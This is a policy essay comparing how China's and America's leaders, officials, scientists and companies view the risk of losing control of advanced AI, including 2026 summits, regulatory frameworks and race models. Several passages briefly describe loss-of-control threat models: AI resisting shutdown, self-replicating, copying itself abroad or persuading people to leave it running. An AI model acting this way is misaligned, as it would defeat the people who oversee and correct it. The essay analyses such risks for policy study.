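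Support for open-weight models is harder to reconcile with fear of losing control. A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone copy, alter and run it, and can never take it back. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026. The planning agency's spokesman boasted that people around the world had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. The agency's action plan, issued the same month, included sharing open-source AI with other countries, according to an earlier issue of *网信产业动态周报*.

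Chinese regulators know that open weights have drawbacks. The 2025 framework was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks, though Sheehan and Singer found its proposed remedy unsatisfying. The 2026 version acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that developers can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't audit them. Beijing may think today's models are too weak to escape in any serious way, which would make publishing them a low-risk way to win users and influence technical standards. If China kept the policy for models that could do AI research by themselves, that would be much stronger evidence of indifference to the risk.

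### A power station or a weapon?

The Economist reported in 2026 that Chinese experts see AI as more like nuclear power than a nuclear weapon. A country that sees AI as a weapon will worry about who gets it first, while one that sees it as a reactor will want to build many and will try to prevent accidents with good design, inspections and emergency shutdowns. The "circuit breakers" in the 2025 framework fit the reactor view.

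*从二阶防控到四阶规避* (翁, 2025) examines at length how China could avoid an AI "Chernobyl accident". Weng Chunlu wrote it as a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. The proposals include safety thresholds, planning for the worst case and building in spare capacity so that one failure doesn't bring down the whole system. The paper is one student's argument and doesn't set policy, but it shows that someone at the party's own school can take catastrophe seriously without suggesting that anyone stop developing AI.

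Chernobyl was a terrible accident, but people contained it. Leaders who have that kind of accident in mind are thinking of what Stix and colleagues call "bounded" loss of control, and they could reasonably accept some risk of it for the sake of growth.

Some people in China compare AI to a weapon rather than a power station. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" in June 2026 and said China needed its own system for attack and defence, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026). He was also selling such a system. 中国电子报 (2026), an electronics trade newspaper, used similar language and called such models both a pressure and an opportunity for Chinese companies. People seem to make the weapon comparison mainly about American AI.

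### Does "loss of control" mean the same thing in Chinese?

The usual Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), an everyday word that also describes a skidding car. Official texts use it for dangers of very different sizes. In the 2026 framework it covers misbehaving AI agents, and also a single warehouse robot or a drone swarm that malfunctions and sets off a chain of accidents. The 2025 framework even uses it for "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The danger there is that terrorists might gain such knowledge from an AI, which could happen even if the AI obeyed its user perfectly.

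The texts also use *shikong* ("loss of control") in the sense familiar from English-language debates. The passages about self-replication and vying with humanity for control could have come from an American safety researcher. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said that the 2025 principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. But counting every *shikong* in Chinese policy as a reference to runaway superintelligence would greatly overstate how much officials talk about it.

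A second word, *anquan* (安全), causes similar trouble because it means both "safety" and "security". An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of accidents, hackers, censorship or all three. The 2026 framework's list of *anquan* risks includes foreign countries cutting off China's supply of chips and software, but few Americans would call their own export controls an AI safety problem.

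"Human control" is ambiguous too. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers whether a person or a computer gives the order, but doesn't address whether anyone could stop a superintelligence. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that even this statement took more than a year to negotiate. He blames Beijing's general suspicion of American proposals to reduce risk and its reluctance to differ publicly from Russia.

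Sheehan and Singer write that the party fears AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". To a Communist Party official, a chatbot that criticises the leadership is already out of control, even if its developers could switch it off immediately. The difference between party control and human control matters less for superintelligence, because an AI that nobody could stop would be outside the party's control too.

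### Scientists who warn and leaders who decide

Some of the clearest Chinese warnings come from scientists. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang Yaqin, of Tsinghua University, helped found a series of international dialogues on AI safety that year. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, is closer to officials than the others because he has chaired a government expert committee on AI governance, but none of the four can order a laboratory to stop training a model.

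Chinese experts also differ in what they worry about. At the fifth of those dialogues, in London in April 2026, the participants issued a joint statement on AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports their warning that groups with limited skills could, within a year, acquire some of the hacking methods that states use. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026) describes talks in February between Tsinghua's security scholars and the Brookings Institution on misuse by terrorists and criminals. Such topics may be easier to discuss with Americans because neither government has to admit that its own AI might be the problem.

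Others do raise the risk. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua lists losing control of AI agents among the risks that China and the United States share, in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Wu Hequan, another member of the engineering academy, wants humans to keep control but stresses how limited current models are, according to China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). Fudan University prepared a study of risks "in the age of superintelligence" for the Shanghai conference.

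TC260 recruits experts to help write the frameworks, so they can influence policy. Contributors to the 2025 version came from leading universities and laboratories, and from companies including Alibaba and Huawei. This explains how ideas from international safety research reached a Chinese government document. It also means that a frightening paragraph may reflect what a few specialists persuaded a committee to include. Xi's repetition of the line about human control is better evidence that the concern has reached China's top leaders, but his version is so brief that it could mean almost any of the things described above.

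### Where the analysts disagree

Sheehan and Singer hold a middle position. They write that China "weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice". But they think Beijing may be giving substance to what had mostly been symbolic talk about safety by working out specific risks and countermeasures. They expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260's pace gives this some support. It drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first framework, and began recruiting people to write a standard for grading risks ten days after the second. But the first standards to take effect dealt with labelling AI-generated content.

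Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety and international cooperation, is more hopeful. Its reports on the state of AI safety in China, which it began publishing in 2023, record growing attention to severe risks among Chinese officials, companies and researchers. They are useful evidence that people in China think about the subject, but less useful for judging how much the leadership would sacrifice for safety, because people can write more research papers and hold more conferences without giving up any capability.

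Some sceptics see the warnings as diplomacy. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, points to the mismatch between Beijing's September warnings and what it was willing to do about them. Сизов reports no sign that anyone coordinated Chen's article with Amodei's essay, though the timing can look suspicious because the article appeared one day after the essay. TC260 had also released its frameworks in September in earlier years.

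Others think the motive is regime security, and Chen's article supports them, since he put hostile forces and ideology first. This explains well what worries the security ministry, but it is a weaker argument that the leaders are insincere about fearing a loss of control. A party that insists on supervising newspapers, companies and churches has an obvious reason to dislike a machine it can't supervise. Its motive would differ from an American safety researcher's, but it could still lead China to restrain its own laboratories.

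The compulsory standard for agents and the promised AI law should help to show how seriously China's leaders take the risk. Rules that cover only content, data leaks and badly behaved assistants would support the sceptics. Beijing could instead require its leading laboratories to prove that they can shut down their most capable models, including those they never release, and could hold back any model that fails. That would be a real burden on Chinese companies, and an unworried government would have little reason to impose it.

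## How seriously do America's leaders take it, and which way does the gap run?

American leaders disagree openly about the risk of losing control of AI. Some people building the most capable systems think losing control could kill everyone, while President Trump talks mostly about beating China. Xi Jinping now sounds more worried than Trump, but American companies sound more worried than Chinese ones. Much depends on whether the worried people in each country could halt a project or order an attack.

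### The president and the vice-president

Vice-President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration on safe and inclusive AI, which China signed. The refusal isn't clear proof of indifference, since the declaration was not binding and Britain also declined to sign, partly because it thought the text did not adequately address national security.

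"Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in Ireland in September 2026, playing down the need for a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). His claim is about the prize rather than the danger, and in the race model it amounts to saying that $W$, the winner's advantage, is close to 1.

A leader can believe this and still fear losing control, but the belief makes restraint less likely. Suppose the leaders of two equally capable states both set $C$, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, at 1.2. A leader who expects the loser to keep 30% of the value of winning will pause if the rival does, while one who expects the winner to take everything will race whether or not the rival pauses.

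At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global regulation that might stifle AI, but he also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so his objection to rules is at least partly about competition. None of these remarks shows how likely he thinks it is that people will lose control of AI.

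### The Treasury

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the AI diplomacy with China, talks about the risks in more detail. Much of his speech in New York on 10 November could have come from Xi. He said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he wanted the talks to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings.

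Bessent has also said things that Xi would not. In May he told CNBC he didn't think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he planned to start from American best practices and values and "roll those out to the world". In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. On 20 November, the day after the leaders met in Shenzhen, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

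These statements are consistent if Bessent's main worry is what hostile people could do with powerful AI. That fits the Treasury's work, which included having the 11 largest American banks patch their software as models such as Anthropic's Mythos became more capable. China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, also named Mythos as a sign of growing danger, so a senior official in each country has described the other's models as a hacking threat.

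Bessent's speech is also hard to interpret because the administration calls all AI "superintelligence", or "SI". When he promises to keep humans in command of SI, he may mean AI that greatly exceeds human ability or the AI in ordinary office software. Testing models before release, like China's reviews of public AI services, would also miss a model that a laboratory used only to build its successor.

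### Congress

Many in Congress fear that China will win the AI contest. In June 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain" of that contest, and Senator Jim Banks shared his concern that China was eroding the American lead (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). This is a fear of domination, and it is a reason for American laboratories to go faster.

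At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to a November article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected that the bill would criminalize existing AI. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December, Newsweek reported.

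Casar has also said that the next Congress should prioritize a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. That would forbid roughly the same intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter by threatening sabotage. A national law would be much less dangerous to enforce, but it would bind only American laboratories.

Either ban would need a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Trump has given no sign that he would sign one. The bill is good evidence that some elected Americans take the danger seriously, but it is very little help in predicting what the United States will do in the next two years.

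### The laboratories

The most alarming American estimates come from people who work on the technology. In September 2026 a senior safety researcher at Anthropic wrote that there was a 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" over the next decade. That is more than 30,000 times the risk Arthur Compton was willing to accept before the first atomic test. Another Anthropic researcher resigned the same month over what he considered reckless risks.

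The estimate is still one person's judgement, and there is no record of past extinctions to check it against. It may also include deaths that people cause deliberately with AI, so it may not reflect only the chance of losing control. Analysts who spoke to ABC News agreed that a runaway AI would threaten both countries, but disagreed about how likely one was.

Company heads have been nearly as blunt in public. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the executives who briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI's risks on 23 September, the day before Trump received Xi at the White House. Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Both companies have announced that they are slowing down somewhat.

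Yet they keep building more capable systems, and cite Chinese competition as a major reason. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might keep working at a laboratory because they think a less careful one would otherwise win, or because they doubt that one company dropping out would change anything. A rival government therefore can't assume that a laboratory will stop just because its staff are frightened.

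### What the two governments said about their meetings

The leaders of both countries have discussed AI several times since 2024. Their governments' accounts of those meetings agree less as time goes on.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same, in nearly the same words |
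| Trump and Xi, Beijing, May 2026 | No explicit mention of the contest over technology | No explicit mention either |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | AI should always remain under human control, with no mention of a military agreement |

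Both governments published the Lima statement, so neither can easily deny having made it. But it concerned only nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden had two months left in office. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports the silence about Beijing but argues that technology mattered a great deal there anyway. Bessent said publicly that month that the two sides were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models.

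In September the two governments agreed on substance but used different names for the technology. The White House announced that both would use Trump's term, "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI" throughout and mentions no agreement on the term. It lists the dialogue on risks and benefits seventh of eight items, between drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The order may mean nothing, but neither government seems to have treated AI as the main subject of the visit.

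How each side described the purpose of the talks matters more. Xi said at the White House that both countries should ensure that AI "is always under human control". But his foreign minister, Wang Yi, afterwards summed up the agreement as an effort to prevent "the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Misuse involves people using a machine that still works as intended, so if Wang's summary is accurate, Xi's point about human control had already faded by the end of the visit.

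The agreement also left unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to tell the other, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described a summit with no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

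The accounts of Shenzhen differ in substance. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". These are different rules, since many military decisions are not major. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, presents the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements. The official report on the Chinese government's website, from the state news agency Xinhua, doesn't mention the agreement. In that report, Xi calls for coordination on AI safety, and Trump talks about good relations and Taiwan.

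A fuller account from China's foreign ministry records Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", but EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in it. China may well have agreed to the military rule and not wanted to publicise it, or Bessent may have made a friendly conversation sound like a commitment. Until both governments publish the same wording, this agreement is weaker than the one reached in Lima. Neither agreement does anything to keep an AI in a civilian laboratory under control.

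In September the two sides promised that the new dialogue would meet in November, and Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would advance the dialogue. Neither his remarks afterwards nor the Chinese report mentions a formal session. The two governments seem to have issued nothing more on AI by 5 December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

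### Chip controls before Shenzhen

On Monday 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier, and that Chinese companies had ordered few.

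Washington had been moving in the opposite direction in the spring. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that by the May summit the US had eased controls on chips including the H200, and China had suspended its controls on rare earths until November. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the November restrictions would test the improved relationship. The two leaders hugged briefly and held hands, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips remained.

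Chip controls are poor evidence of whether Washington fears losing control of AI. A government would impose them if it feared Chinese domination, but also if it expected careless Chinese engineers to build something uncontrollable. If both fears are equally likely to lead to tighter rules, the rules give an observer no reason to change their mind about which fear Washington holds. Other factors also affected the timing, including disputed spying allegations connected with Nvidia.

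The controls make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train large models but place no limit on American laboratories, which shows that Washington wants to slow China's project and not its own. Beijing may see an American request for cooperation on safety, made in the same week, as part of the same effort to stay ahead.

### Which way the gap runs

The summits of 2026 suggest that China worries about losing control of AI and the United States doesn't. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi urging safeguards in Washington with Trump resisting curbs, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) drew the same contrast in Shenzhen. American commentators often assume the reverse, and each view fits some groups of people but not others.

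| Level | United States | China | Who seems more worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Trump opposes global rules and stresses winning, but admits there are harms | Xi repeatedly says that AI must stay under human control | China, judging by speeches |
| Officials | Bessent wants testing and human judgement, and calls a Chinese lead the biggest risk | Regulators describe models resisting shutdown, while the spy chief stresses subversion and hacking | China slightly, on paper |
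| Scientists | Some publicly give high odds of extinction | Several prominent ones have signed similar warnings | Similar, though Americans are louder |
| Companies | Anthropic and OpenAI warn of catastrophe and have slowed somewhat | Huawei's Eric Xu advised speeding up until the risks became visible | The United States |

The claim that America worries about losing control of AI and China doesn't holds up best for companies. But a Chinese executive would risk much more by contradicting Xi in public than an American executive would by contradicting the president, so silence from Chinese companies is weaker evidence of unconcern than silence from American ones would be.

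The claim is wrong about both scientists and officials. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the same 2023 statement about extinction as Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China's regulators have published a more specific account of how AI might escape control than Bessent has given, though their framework remains voluntary.

The reverse claim, that China now worries and America doesn't, rests mostly on what Xi and Trump have said. Suppose an observer starts out 30% sure that each man fears losing control of AI. With the invented numbers used earlier for a speech about runaway AI, Xi's speeches would raise the estimate for him to 39%. Suppose also that a president who feared losing control would still talk as Trump does half the time, to look strong or protect American companies, while an unworried one would do so 90% of the time. The estimate for Trump would then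 fall to 19%. That is a real difference, but on these numbers the observer should still think that each man is probably not worried.

The two countries' positions in the race weaken the evidence further. China is behind, so it would gain from a general slowdown whatever its leaders thought of the risk, and the United States would give up more. Even if the two leaders agreed completely about the technology, one would expect China's to ask for restraint and America's to resist it. Bessent came close to saying this in May, when he linked the existence of the talks to America's lead.

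The two governments differ much less in their actions than in their speeches, and hardly at all in what they have given up because of the risk. Neither has halted a project of its own, capped how capable a model may become, or let the other's inspectors into a laboratory. China's compulsory reviews are mainly about political content, and the American chip controls restrict only a rival.

Xi expresses more concern than Trump, and American laboratories express more concern than Chinese ones, but neither comparison shows how concerned either country is as a whole.

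### When the worried people don't decide

The Americans who most fear losing control of AI are mainly researchers, company heads and a few members of Congress. None of them can order an attack on a Chinese data centre or sign a treaty. Their influence depends on how much the government lets companies set the pace of AI development.

The extended race model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the United States has the modest lead used earlier, which gives it a 73% chance of winning if both countries act alike. Suppose also that the president sets $C$ at 1 and the leading companies set it at 10.

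| Who sets the American pace | If China's leaders set $C$ at 1 | If China's leaders set $C$ at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The president | Both countries race | Both race or both pause |
| The companies | America pauses and China races | Both pause |

The same American beliefs lead to different outcomes depending on who is in charge. In the president's row, a joint pause is possible only because the United States is ahead. If the two countries were level, the president would race even if China wanted to pause.

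The companies' row assumes that American companies act as one. If four leading companies each had a 60% chance of holding back, and decided independently, all four would do so only 13% of the time. In practice, each company watches the others, which could make them either more cautious or less. A government that wanted speed could also give its contracts to whichever company didn't slow down. A president who wanted to slow all four wouldn't have to persuade each one if the president had the legal authority to stop them.

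China's ruling party can overrule companies more easily than the American government can, so moderate concern in Xi's office would probably restrain laboratories more than strong concern among scientists. Eric Xu's advice to speed up would matter little if Beijing ordered Huawei to stop. But Chinese scientists have few ways to slow development without Xi's support, so their concern may have little effect if his speeches are only diplomacy. A Chinese leader who changed his mind could quickly slow development or speed it up.

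In both countries, the head of state decides whether to make threats. An American president who mainly fears Chinese domination has a reason to threaten a Chinese AI project no matter how safely China runs it. A careful project may even look worse to him, because it is more likely to produce a superintelligence that China controls. Being careful would then not protect China from sabotage, and an American threat would restrain China without making its laboratories any safer. If the president also feared loss of control, he could offer to leave slower and better-supervised projects alone.

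Warnings from American laboratories may have more effect in Beijing than in Washington. The first version of the sabotage rule set out earlier breaks even at a 10% chance that the rival will lose control. A Chinese leader who applied the Anthropic researcher's figure to a single American project would be at that point, though the rule's numbers are invented and the researcher was writing about AI in general over a decade. Still, a rival may well believe engineers who admit that their own product could kill everyone, because they gain little by saying so. Their warnings could make China more willing to threaten American data centres even if nobody in Washington acted on them.

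## Why might the two leaderships see the risk differently?

The best-supported explanation is that leaders disagree about whether superintelligence is coming soon, and so about whether losing control of it is a practical problem. Who brings them the warnings also seems to matter. A country's position in the race and its need for growth explain more about what its government says and does than about what its leaders believe, and national culture explains less than any of these other factors.

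Any explanation has to account for why worry about AI differs within each country and can shift quickly. Trump and Anthropic differ in how much they worry, as do Huawei's Eric Xu and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Trump's tone also changed in ten weeks, which a lasting national trait can't explain. In mid-September 2026 he likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who raised scenarios that would not happen, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by 21 November he had said that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi agreed on "some joint guardrails".

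### Are some nations just more cautious?

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people choose which dangers to fear partly to defend the kind of society they prefer. For example, people who distrust big business will worry about pollution, and people who value authority will worry about disorder. Every country contains both sorts of people, so the theory explains disagreement within a country better than disagreement between countries. It would explain why China's spy chief sees subversion as a danger of AI, but it is easy to apply after the fact and hard to use for prediction.

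Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, studies the visions of a good future that governments pursue through technology. In 2009 she and Sang-Hyun Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as the regulator of a technology that might get out of control, while South Korean officials wanted "atoms for development". China's plan to spread AI through the economy resembles the South Korean vision. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* traces Chinese optimism to the "Century of Humiliation", when foreign powers dominated the country. People with that history in mind may see lacking the technology as the greater danger. Yet the American government, which once promised to contain nuclear power, now resists rules on AI, so a vision of one technology doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

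Researchers have tested the idea of national risk attitudes most thoroughly by comparing the United States with Europe. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) compiled a list of 2,878 risks, drew 100 at random, and scored how strictly each side regulated them in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average, they found no significant difference, and only a modest shift towards greater European caution after about 1990.

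*Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) reports that Europe became more precautionary about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States became more precautionary about mad cow disease, fine-particle air pollution, smoking and terrorism. In the paper's random sample, the two sides switched places as the more cautious one on only 5% of risks. The paper therefore disputes the political scientist David Vogel's argument that Europe overtook America in caution around 1990, saying that he generalised from a few prominent cases. It attributes the differences to particular crises and to the people and institutions that dealt with each risk. *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) had earlier considered five broad explanations, including political systems, trade protectionism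 and legal systems, and found that none fully fitted.

These studies measured rules rather than beliefs, and they did not cover China. In 1998, the psychologists Elke Weber and Christopher Hsee compared Chinese and American respondents by asking what they would pay for risky investments. The Chinese respondents offered more, mainly because they thought the investments were less risky. When the two groups considered a risk equally large, they were about equally willing to take it. Investments are very different from superintelligence, but two leaderships could similarly disagree about the size of a danger without either being more reckless.

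### Do they expect superintelligence?

Leaders who think superintelligence is decades away have little reason to spend anything on controlling it now. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, one Chinese think tank with ties to the state acknowledged in a report that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

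In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced. The two countries' experts also tend to expect different routes to AGI. American laboratories mostly expect AI to speed up its own development by writing code and doing research. Many Chinese scientists think that AI will also need to act in the physical world, through robots, and learn from the results. Zheng Nanning, a professor who briefed China's Politburo in April 2025, describes AGI this way. Learning through robots and factories would take far longer than improving software, so a leader who expected it would have less reason to fear that AI might suddenly escape control. Qian points out that each theory suits the strengths of the country that favours it, which are chips in America and factories in China.

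Others think Beijing already believes in AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the party-state sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary. Its evidence includes a statement by the head of Alibaba that AGI is a certainty. The Wire China says it is a misconception that Beijing's focus on economic uses means it does not believe in AGI. Chinese laboratories are also automating their own research. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and the company MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its new code. But this does not show that they believe in superintelligence, since a company can automate programming just to save money.

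jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AGI but not superintelligence. If officials think the same, that would explain why their rules deal with misbehaving agents but contain so little about a system that nobody could stop.

Belief in AGI also varies between US administrations. The Wire China reports that the Biden administration restricted chip exports partly to secure an American lead in AGI, while Trump's administration has seemed more sceptical about AGI and superintelligence. The Biden case also shows that leaders can believe in AGI and respond mainly by trying to build it first, so expecting superintelligence isn't enough to make leaders fear it, though it is probably necessary.

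If this explanation is right, leaders should become more worried as they come to expect superintelligence sooner. The explanation would look wrong if Beijing accepted that superintelligence was a few years away and still treated loss of control as a minor problem. So far, the expectation and the worry seem to be growing together. In mid-November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an article warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflicted with human expectations and threatened human survival. The article didn't call for slowing down. Some readers took it as the journal's own view.

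### Does the follower want rules and the leader freedom?

As the leader in AI, the United States has a reason to play down the danger, while China has a reason to play it up. American politics offers plenty of evidence of the American incentive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents politicians from both parties invoking the race with China, and concludes that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulation. Even Sam Altman, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, asked the Senate in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

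But what a follower gains depends on the rule. A cap on model capability would let it catch up, while a pause that froze both countries in place would keep it behind. That is why the leader in the extended race model is more willing to pause than the follower. In September 2026, the leading American companies asked for a slowdown. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. They were apparently thinking of a pause that would preserve the American lead.

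Chinese officials have paid more attention to the safety of the country's underlying AI models as those models have approached the frontier, according to Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group. When the models lagged, she writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on Xi's speech in July, officials treated their safety as a distant problem. Her account counts against the view that China's interest in safety comes only from being behind, since that interest should then fade as China catches up. Lu suggests that Beijing wants to look like a credible global leader, which would be a strategic motive too. A simpler possibility is that officials take the danger more seriously because China may soon have dangerous models of its own.

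A country's position in the AI race also can't explain why Anthropic and the White House disagree, since both are on the leading side. Position is more useful for predicting which rules a government will accept than for judging how afraid its leaders are.

### Does one-party rule make leaders more afraid or less?

The Communist Party's insistence on control gives it a reason to fear runaway AI, but the party might also trust its own supervision too much. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up the people responsible. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug. A superintelligence would want to prevent that, and might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. Arresting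 its developers would not remove copies on computers abroad.

The political system also affects which dangers people spend their time on. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) writes that Americans debate safety versus speed, while the Chinese mainly debate control versus speed. A Chinese developer has more immediate reason to worry about politically sensitive output, which could cost it future business, than about what a model might do several years from now.

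An explanation that allows for both more fear and less is hard to disprove, so it needs a more specific test. If leaders worry too little because they trust the agencies that do the supervising, those agencies should be among the least worried. The evidence is mixed. The security minister left runaway AI off his list of dangers, but a committee under the internet regulator wrote the most detailed official account of it.

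Other Chinese agencies have other priorities. The planning agency and the industry ministry are trying to raise the use of AI agents and smart devices to more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. All these bodies answer to the same party. China has also had the same party and leader the whole time that official attention to loss of control has been growing, so one-party rule alone can't explain the change.

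### Does a government that needs growth worry less?

Chinese policy advisers often repeat a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A government that needs AI to create growth will be reluctant to restrict it. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces how Beijing has tightened and loosened its AI rules as the economy and its view of Chinese technology have changed.

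| Period | Economy | How Beijing saw Chinese AI | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Catching up | Minimal |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Largely caught up | Strict |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, and high youth unemployment | Behind, after ChatGPT | Looser |
| From early 2025 | Weak | Competitive again, after DeepSeek | Early signs of tightening |

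In the third period, regulators drafted a rule that would have required AI companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output. They softened it within three months, after scholars and companies objected.

China's economy and its technological confidence moved in opposite directions in 2025, so that year helps show which had more influence on its AI rules. Beijing adopted labelling requirements that March and began work on the compulsory standard for AI agents in 2026. These are not severe restrictions, but confidence seems to have mattered more, since a government concerned mainly with growth should have kept its rules loose.

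However, this cycle describes policy rather than fear of AI. Chinese scientists began warning more often about catastrophic risks in 2023, just as regulators were loosening the rules. Economic need can also make a government more cautious. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear that AI will cause unemployment has risen sharply in China over two years and, as far as outsiders can tell, has reached senior officials. A government that feared mass unemployment would have an economic reason to slow AI down, even if it dismissed the risk of losing control.

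### Who carried the warnings to officials?

English-speaking researchers did most of the early work on losing control of AI. Officials in each country have heard about the risk from different people. In Washington, company executives dominate the debate, so a sceptic can dismiss a warning as marketing or an attempt to shut out competitors. In Beijing, professors sit on the advisory bodies and have more influence than executives, according to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024).

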